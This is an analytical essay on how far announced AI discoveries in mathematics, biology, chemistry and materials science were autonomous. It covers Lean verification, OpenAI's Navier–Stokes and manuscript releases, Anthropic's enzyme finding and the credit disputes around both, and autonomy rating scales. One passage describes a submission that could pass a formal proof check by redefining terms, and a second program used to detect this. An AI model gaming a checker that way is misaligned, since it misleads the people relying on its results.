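If Lean's small central checker accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved is true, and nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof. This is a large advantage over human reading when machine-written proofs are long. The lack of a formal proof is weaker evidence against an argument, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, or may need standard results that nobody has translated yet.

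The Lean proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended question. If someone wants to know whether the cubes of two positive integers can add up to the cube of a third, but forgets to write "positive" in the formal version, Lean will correctly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a solution, even though no positive integers work.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. For another, the answer depended on which of several definitions of density Erdős had in mind. The same valid proofs could therefore have been reported as nine, seven or four successes.

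A submission could also pass without solving the problem if it redefined a term so that the statement became trivially true. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom used a second program in their benchmark to compare the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy.

Even a correct formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or whether claims about the problem's history are true. OpenAI published Lean proofs for its ten August results and said the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

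A Lean file also doesn't show who had the idea behind the proof. It would be the same whether the model worked alone or a mathematician supplied the decisive construction. OpenAI says that its system generated the arguments for the ten results and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs. Outsiders would need the full prompts and run records to check this.

### Navier–Stokes

A month later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI made a far bigger claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI announced that its system had proved they do not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

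OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes fairly openly how people directed the work. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones and on "a few other high-impact problems". They divided the AI agents into groups and told each group which version of the Navier–Stokes problem to prove or disprove.

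The staff also assigned some easier questions. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, received this kind of guidance. It produced its proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

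OpenAI says the mathematical content of these follow-up prompts came from the agents, which would make the proof the system's own work in an important sense. But people steered the project throughout, and they made a judgement about research priorities when they abandoned the other problems for this one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which is more accurate than calling the whole project autonomous.

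The attempt count is incomplete. OpenAI says it tried all six open Millennium problems, but it doesn't list the other high-impact problems or say what the agents achieved on them. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all problems, with about 130 billion spent on Navier–Stokes and about 170 billion on the rest. The failures on the other Millennium problems are also weak evidence of what the model can do, because people cut those attempts short. Quanta Magazine quotes an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

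The proof also depended on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way of building singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. By 2023 they had used it on the Euler equations, but the force pushing their fluid lacked the smoothness that the prize problem requires. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system and a competing team both relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

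The competing team was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems, using models from several companies, including OpenAI, and their progress had started the rumour. They announced a result on the Euler equations twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work and benefited from it. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

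OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the version of the Euler problem with an outside force, whereas its own agents had solved the version without one. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the model may have absorbed some of their ideas without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The Lean proof can't show whether it did, and an outsider would have to examine the training data to find out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider concern that researchers may doubt whether they can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

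The rumour that someone had just solved two famous problems may itself have been a hint. OpenAI's staff believed it, and by the time they contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, they thought Navier–Stokes was one of the two. A similar hint made a large difference in the Nikodym experiment, when AlphaEvolve was told that a better bound was possible. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result, and it is unclear from its account whether the rumour also played a part.

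Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians behind the AlphaEvolve experiments, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof still needs examination.

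### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, this time with a rough count of attempts. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and organised the results into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate for the model. A family can include several related results or alternative proofs of the same one, and some manuscripts report only partial progress. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved many more problems. Reporting the 4,000 is still a great improvement on the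 August announcement, because readers can see that the model failed to produce a publishable result on most of what it tried.

Mathematicians can't see which problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. With a full list, mathematicians could work out whether the model does well across a field or only on neglected questions like those in the Google DeepMind sweep.

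It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the work would be more autonomous, but the success rate would be harder to interpret, since a model might propose questions that suit its own methods.

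OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the zeta manuscript for readability.

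If the claim is accurate, people contributed much less to these results during the runs than they did to Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose them. A single prompt could contain one sentence or a detailed plan. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

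The manuscripts came out before all the results had been fully checked. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative who said that about half of the results had not been fully verified. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The advisory group has said that its involvement doesn't validate the results.

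The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but few people had had time to read the rest, so the overall error rate was unknown. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean verification.

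Reading the manuscripts will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his area, considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to release but left much of the work of judging them to mathematicians.

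The FrontierMath Erdős list provides the most informative outside evidence, because Bloom had picked its problems for their difficulty before the release. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, credits OpenAI's release with solving many of them at once and links to its Lean proofs. Mathematicians had given most of the listed problems a great deal of attention in recent decades, so obscurity cannot easily explain these successes. OpenAI has not said how many of the 68 it tried, or how many times.

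## Separating the human share in laboratory discoveries

When an AI system contributes to a discovery in biology or chemistry, companies usually disclose that people did the laboratory work, so this causes few arguments. People argue more about how much scientists narrowed the search before the AI began, which of its suggestions they chose to test, and whether somebody already knew the answer.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

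All of these questions came up after Anthropic announced its virus enzyme system on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's post *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous. It also introduces the company's new biology laboratory as a place for research "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

The scientific account is the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by six Anthropic researchers, including Yoon and Athukoralage. They were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Standard software searches DNA databases for features that people specify in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to list. An expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether language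 models could do this reading.

People chose the enzyme family and the database, wrote the prompt and supplied five example enzymes. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the prompt directed the agents towards undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme's gene but didn't mention repeated DNA. This was a substantial hint, because microbial reverse transcriptases often work with a neighbouring gene.

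About 950 agents then worked for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* gives the figures for the first stages of the selection count.

| What remained | Number | Who removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse transcriptases found | Over 200,000 | |
| Candidate systems | About 3,500 | Claude agents |
| Candidates with a written report | 20 | Claude agents |
| System announced | 1 | Anthropic's scientists |

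SMARTmania describes how the agents found the repeats. A supervising agent sent another to inspect the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, saw a short motif recurring at intervals and called the region "spectacular". It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for people to review.

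The AI system therefore did most of the selection. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that letting Claude judge what was interesting was "a real shift" from asking it to analyse a particular dataset. But people made the final selection, from 20 reports to the one system they announced, and did all the laboratory work.

The people involved were unusually well qualified to make that choice. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog post quoted in the CNN report that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Less experienced researchers given the same 20 reports might have tested a different one.

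### Ten more searches missed the pattern

Yoon and colleagues also report that none of ten further search runs found the repeats. Few companies publish a result like this, and it changes what readers can infer from the discovery about Claude's reliability.

If a search found the pattern half the time, ten misses in a row would happen about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 60% if it found the pattern 5% of the time. Ten misses are compatible with any success rate up to about 28%. Including the original run, for one success in eleven, would be misleading, because nobody would have been counting searches for this pattern if that run had missed it.

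The low rate applies only to this pattern. The other searches might have found different systems that were just as interesting. To measure how often Claude finds anything worth testing, experts would have to grade the reports from all eleven runs without knowing which contained the announced system. The 950 agents in the original run divided up one search, so they don't count as 950 attempts.

The ten misses don't make the repeats less real, but they mean that a laboratory giving Claude the same task once should not expect to find the repeats, and that a biologist who relies on a single search could miss a good deal.

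### What the experiments showed

Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. The company's experiments indicate that the virus produces separate short RNAs from the repeats. SMARTmania adds that 15 minutes after one virus, SA1, infects a staphylococcus cell, these RNAs make up as much as 8% of the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. That figure comes from measurements other scientists had already published, so part of the evidence for ART depends on earlier laboratory work.

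Nobody has shown what ART does, and Anthropic's scientists have not established that the enzyme is active or uses the short RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR concerns only the arrangement of the DNA, which also differs between the two. The gaps between repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long in ART and about 30 in CRISPR, and ART has none of the genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote on X that the company suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said in the CNN report that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Engelhart's description fits the evidence better. Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, read the report before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing",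 which does not imply that the system's function is known.

The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 *Journal of Virology* article that described it in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts form one family of systems. This is a smaller discovery than "a novel enzyme system" suggests, although CRISPR research also began when someone noticed odd repeats.

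### The dispute with Mario Rodríguez Mestre

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings. It calls such systems "jumbotrons", after the giant viruses that carry them. In an Anadolu news agency interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre says the overlap covers the same genes in the same viruses and similar families of proteins.

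He had also used Claude heavily, with extensions that gave it access to parts of his research environment, including Google Drive project files and Slack messages. He said in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that Claude could also read his thesis manuscript and his emails with collaborators.

Anthropic denied that it had benefited from this material. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. Anthropic described Claude's key contribution as identifying the array of RNA molecules and the associated protein. Mestre replied that his group had found both more than a year earlier.

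These statements can all be true, because priority and independence are separate questions, as they were for the rediscovered proofs in mathematics. Mestre's group may have found the system first, and Claude may have found it independently in public DNA data. Anthropic was right to call ART unpublished, and its agents could not have found Mestre's work by searching the literature.

Mestre has offered two explanations and says he can't prove either. He thinks the less likely one is that his material reached Claude through training. Giving Claude access to his files would not be enough, because one customer's documents don't carry over into another customer's session. Anthropic would have had to train on the material, or somebody would have had to pass it on.

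Mestre thinks people probably contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told Anadolu that the biological problem in the prompt was very narrow and that experts had prepared the dataset beforehand. Anthropic's own account partly supports him, since its scientists chose the enzyme family, pointed the agents towards neighbouring genes and supplied examples.

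In elDiarioAR, Mestre gives a much more serious version of this explanation, in which Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and deliberately guided Claude to them. He has produced no evidence for this, and the ten failed searches count against it. If the scientists had designed the prompt and data to lead Claude to ART, Claude should have found it in more of the searches, provided they all used the same prompt and data. The failed searches are also weak evidence against the training explanation, although a model might use a partly memorized fact only occasionally.

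### What evidence could decide it

Anthropic could test the steering explanation by publishing the full prompt, the reasons for choosing the five examples, the steps that produced the dataset and the complete logs of all eleven searches. The Irish Times reports that the company's scientists did not describe their precise prompts. The most informative part of the logs would be where the supervising agent decided to inspect that stretch of DNA.

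Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and that certain signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that Claude noticed the pattern for itself once it had the sequence, but it doesn't explain why an agent looked at that region. The 2021 article could have made the region interesting without Mestre's files. However, a model might also give a sensible reason for a choice that its training had influenced.

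Testing the training explanation requires evidence from inside the company. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts, his group's names for the system and its lists of genes. The auditor would also need to know what kind of account he used and its settings, because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats from users who permit it since 2025. Another test would be to ask the model about these enzymes without giving it the DNA. If it described the repeats from memory, the claim of independence would be seriously weakened, but if it couldn't, that would not prove it had never seen the work.

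Published accounts vary on when Mestre found the system, and dated drafts from his group could settle who found it first. ElDiarioAR dates his discovery to 2022, while The Irish Times says he identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. In the Anadolu interview, which Sabah carried on 16 October 2026, Mestre still said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his work. He has decided to stop using Claude and is moving his research to open-source models.

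### Robin and the drug for an eye disease

Drug discovery involves people at more stages, because every promising suggestion needs an assay (a standard laboratory test). *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that combines agents that read papers with one that analyses data. The paper presents it as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new therapeutic candidate, but also calls the approach "semi-autonomous".

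People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed possible mechanisms and ways to test them in the laboratory. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The chosen strategy was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then proposed and ranked drugs. People tested some of them on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next experiments, eventually identifying ripasudil.

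The table compares this project with a search for leukaemia drugs by Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards an AI co-scientist*.

| Stage | Robin, eye disease | Co-Scientist, leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | People | People |
| Proposing drugs | Robin | Co-Scientist |
| Ranking the proposals | Robin | Co-Scientist, then medical experts |
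| Running the assays | People | People |
| Analysing the results | Robin, with prompts from experts | People |
| Choosing what to report | People | People |

Robin did more of the intellectual work. Its data agent analysed the same results several times and combined the answers, so the system did this selection automatically. People still had to turn its outlines into working laboratory procedures, and specialists wrote the prompts that the data agent depended on. The statement that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses makes these human contributions easy to miss.

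The finding is also narrower than "a novel treatment" suggests. Ripasudil was already approved in Japan for glaucoma, and Robin proposed using it for a different eye disease. The experiments showed an effect on cells in a dish, which justifies further research but doesn't show that the drug helps patients. To find out how much Robin's ranking contributed, researchers would also have to test drugs it ranked low, preferably without knowing how each drug was ranked.

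### What Co-Scientist already had in its prompt

Google presents Co-Scientist as a collaborator for scientists. A researcher describes a goal, and the system generates hypotheses, criticises them, makes them compete in a tournament and revises the best. The researcher can add ideas or feedback along the way. Stronger claims of autonomy came mostly from news coverage of one case, including a February 2025 BBC headline that AI had cracked in two days a superbug problem that had taken scientists years.

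The problem came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who study cf-PICIs, short stretches of DNA that use viruses to move between bacteria. The team wanted to know how nearly identical cf-PICIs end up in different bacterial species. Its experiments had shown that cf-PICIs build their own shells and attach tails taken from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail lets it enter a new host. The team gave Co-Scientist the question before publishing this answer, and the system ranked the same explanation first.

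The prompt contained a page of background and earlier papers, including one the team had published in 2023. The title of that paper states that this family of elements, the cf-PICIs, "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The question established that cf-PICIs cross between species. Co-Scientist had to infer that they could take tails from viruses that infect different species. Penadés later told New Scientist that the pieces had already been published, but separately.

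Co-Scientist still had to supply the missing step, which experts had not found obvious. It also ranked the right hypothesis first, which counts in its favor because people who already knew the answer could easily have picked it out of a long list. But comparing its two days with the scientists' several years is unfair, because they spent much of that time establishing the facts in the prompt and proving the answer by experiment, while Co-Scientist produced only a hypothesis. A better comparison would give other microbiologists the same page and papers and see how many reached the same idea in two days.

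A study of liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) included a small human comparison. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University narrowed the search considerably by asking Co-Scientist for drug targets only among the proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of its three suggested targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue, while drugs against the two targets Peltz picked did not. This is encouraging, but if exactly two of the five targets work, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time.

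### Kosmos and the accuracy of its conclusions

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing a report. People give it the dataset and an objective, and it does no laboratory work. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports and judged 79.4% accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement.

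| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining several results | 57.9% |

A discovery usually belongs in the last row, because it involves saying what the results mean. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type and the errors are independent, all three statements would be right only about 41% of the time. The interpretation figure is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, it is based on just 19 statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

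People therefore have a lot to do after Kosmos finishes. The paper highlights seven discoveries from work with academic collaborators, who supplied the data and objectives and could judge which findings mattered. Three are useful tests because they reproduced results that human researchers had already obtained but that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs. The paper presents the other four as new contributions.

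Seven good findings don't show how often Kosmos produces one. To work that out, a reader would also need the number of runs and the findings that the collaborators set aside. When Edison launched Kosmos, it acknowledged that the system often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that the company often runs it several times on the same objective. The collaborators estimated that one run did the equivalent of six months of their own work, but that estimate measures effort and doesn't subtract the time needed to find the wrong conclusions.

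### A-Lab, where robots did the experiments

Automated laboratories still need this kind of judgement. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. A-Lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, measured the products with X-rays and adjusted recipes that failed. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of the targets in 17 days.

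A-Lab's selection count was clear and its attempts included the failures, but its criterion for success was a problem. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They found serious errors in the automated analysis. They also argued that many predicted compounds were ordered versions of known disordered materials, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and that the data did not show that A-Lab had made the ordered versions.

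Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but conceded that people could analyse the X-ray data better. The robots ran the experiments on their own, but it took chemists who knew the older materials to dispute what the robots had made.

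## Describing human involvement: autonomy levels, interaction cards and selection counts

The makers of Robin and A-Lab both used the word "autonomous", although people ran every assay for Robin and robots mixed and heated the powders for A-Lab. Several groups have proposed scales and forms that would describe human involvement in more detail. A good test of each is whether it would show that people had run a system many times and kept one output.

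### Google DeepMind's two scales

The Aletheia team at Google DeepMind (Feng and colleagues) has made a proposal for mathematics, its own field. The team observes that often only a handful of mathematicians can judge a new result, so exaggerated claims spread easily on social media. It blames mathematicians as well as AI companies, and describes the extra publicity mathematicians get for overstating the AI's part in their own work as a "somewhat perverse incentive".

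An *autonomy level* is a step on a scale of how much of the work the AI did without people. The idea comes from the numbered levels for self-driving cars. A separate rating covers the importance of the mathematics, because an AI can work alone on something trivial.

| AI contribution | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H: primarily human | People produce the core mathematics; AI does minor work, such as literature searches or routine proofs |
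| C: collaboration | People and AI both contribute something essential |
| A: essentially autonomous | AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention |

| Significance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a student exercise |
| 1: minor novelty | New, but not enough for a professional research paper |
| 2: publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
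| 3: major advance | Publishable in one of the five leading general journals |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | A result of importance to a whole generation |

Each result gets a letter and a number. Feng and colleagues rate their eigenweights paper A2, the solution to Erdős problem 1051 A1, and their three other new Erdős results A0. These ratings are a useful corrective to headlines about problems that stayed open for decades. They also warn that Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, so an A2 result doesn't mean AI has caught up with mathematicians.

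The letters are harder to assign. One paper rated H2 is about algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty. It needed a bound that several number theorists had worked on, and Aletheia found a better one than any person or other AI system had. The team still counts the paper as primarily human, partly on the grounds that the authors could have supplied the AI's contribution themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the weaker bound the mathematicians had found.

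Level A doesn't count choosing the problem or choosing among the answers as human involvement. Feng and colleagues give the eigenweights paper an A because people contributed only to the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions". They give the four Erdős results an A because people only corrected minor inaccuracies, although mathematicians went through 212 of Aletheia's answers to find them. The team's separate paper about these results has "semi-autonomous" in its title. Both descriptions are defensible, because the A applies to the proofs and "semi-autonomous" to the project, but a reader who sees only the A won't learn about the other 208 answers.

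### What an interaction card includes

Feng and colleagues also propose a *human–AI interaction card*, a short document, published with a result, that records the decisive prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three exchanges. A person asks for the eigenweights of one family of groups, called type A, and Aletheia returns a "fully correct solution", with its main techniques listed. The person then asks about types C and D, and Aletheia solves each with a variation on the same techniques. The card links to the raw prompts and outputs.

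This is more informative than "A2" because it shows that a person had divided the problem into three families and that, according to this account, Aletheia needed no correction between them.

A second card, for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, shows a division of labour that the letter C doesn't indicate. The paper proves inequalities about networks. Google's Gemini Deep Think solved the first problem outright. For a harder extension, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians worked out the details and devised simpler proofs. This reverses the more common arrangement, in which people plan a project and hand the details to the AI.

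However, according to a footnote elsewhere in the same paper, the mathematicians also gave the prompt for the harder problem to other models and kept Aletheia's answer, the only one they found useful. The card shows only the question and Aletheia's answer.

A third card summarises in five entries how mathematicians and two AI systems generalised the solution to problem 1051. When the team later tried to repeat this work with a different system, they found the original interaction "too messy to replicate exactly". Whoever summarises a long conversation has to leave things out, and decides which wrong turns to omit.

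The team's suggested minimum standard has the same weakness. Under it, authors would publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new insights. A failed attempt usually contains no such insight, so authors could meet the standard without mentioning any failures.

A table in the same paper is much more informative because it gives the outcome for both versions of Aletheia on each of the ten FirstProof problems. For problem 7, the only one whose solution the team considers worth publishing, one version produced a critically flawed proof and the other a correct one. An interaction card for the correct proof would contain only one question and one answer, omitting the flawed proof.

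### Scales for whole systems

King proposes a scale for all the sciences, with six levels defined by what people still have to do.

| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: one task | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Control the programme and repeatedly select, approve or pass on information |
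| 3: closed loop | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

King wants researchers to report a system's autonomy level separately from how capable and reliable it is and how much its discoveries matter. A Level 3 system may discover something important, while a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

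King's Level 2 includes "substantial human selection", which most scales don't mention. But the higher levels don't rule selection out, since a Level 4 project has review points, and people could discard forty reports at one of them. The levels also describe the system, so a system that chooses its own experiments within a run could qualify for Level 3 even if people later pick one run out of thirty.

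*AutoResearch AI* (2026) focuses more on who has the authority to accept a result. Its second level, "human-verified, AI-executed", includes systems that complete long stretches of research but still depend on people to judge the outcome. To reach the next level, a system must produce credible work without people routinely checking each step. A reader could learn from this scale that people judged the results, but not how many results they chose from. A project that accepted its only draft and one that accepted the best of a thousand could both be at the second level.

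In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) rate autonomy separately for each task in a project, since a researcher may let an agent run experiments but use it only as a consultant on theory. At their highest level, an agent works through a research plan for hours or days. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention. Even at this level, they consider regular review and course correction part of the method, and the researcher decides which results merit publication.

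*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a Chinese team built a language model with the help of many AI agents. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents had handled each kind of work. They rated running experiments, monitoring and deployment higher, and found that designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms depended more on human judgement. A single rating for the whole project would have hidden this difference. However, the contributors were assessing their own project, and a high rating for running experiments doesn't show how many experiments people looked at before choosing one.

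### One system at several levels

These scales can give very different impressions of the same system. ChemCrow is a language model connected to chemistry software. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) uses it as an example of its top level, where an AI conducts the entire cycle of discovery independently. Ding and colleagues place it one level below their closed-loop category and record that people approve its work step by step. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* also places Robin at its top level, although people did all of Robin's laboratory work.

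The paper by The AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold could receive very different ratings on different scales. Ding and colleagues put the system at Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 because its results feed back into its next steps. If the Aletheia team's letters applied outside mathematics, the paper would probably get an A, since nobody edited it. On the *AutoResearch AI* scale, the project would belong at the second level because people decided which drafts were good enough. On King's scale, it could be at Level 3 if the rating covers a single run, but would be at Level 2 if it includes the choices people made between runs.

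Even people using the same scale disagree. The two coders in Ding and colleagues' survey gave the same autonomy level to only five of the ten systems they both rated. The second coder relied on abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement, but most readers of an announcement have even less information.

Ding and colleagues base their autonomy levels on five questions: who chooses the problem, who judges the results, who carries out the work, whether results change the hypothesis, and whether the team discloses what happened. The separate answers would be more useful than the level that summarises them. If a system does everything except judge its results, readers should know that.

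Their survey also records whether each team disclosed its number of attempts and its method of selection. This comes closest to passing the test, but a yes-or-no answer is too coarse. The survey gives The AI Scientist-v2 a "yes", although the 2025 report it cites doesn't give the number of seeds. It also lists a "reduced template" as the system's only human entry point, which leaves out the people who picked the ideas and manuscripts.

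### How laboratories rate their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

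In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5, so most of the work was at AL3, under close direction. Anthropic describes AL4 with the word "leads", which is easy to mistake for a claim that no human was in charge. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "driven by", which is even easier to misread.

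Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. For example, a model might miss unrecorded guidance that a researcher gave in person.

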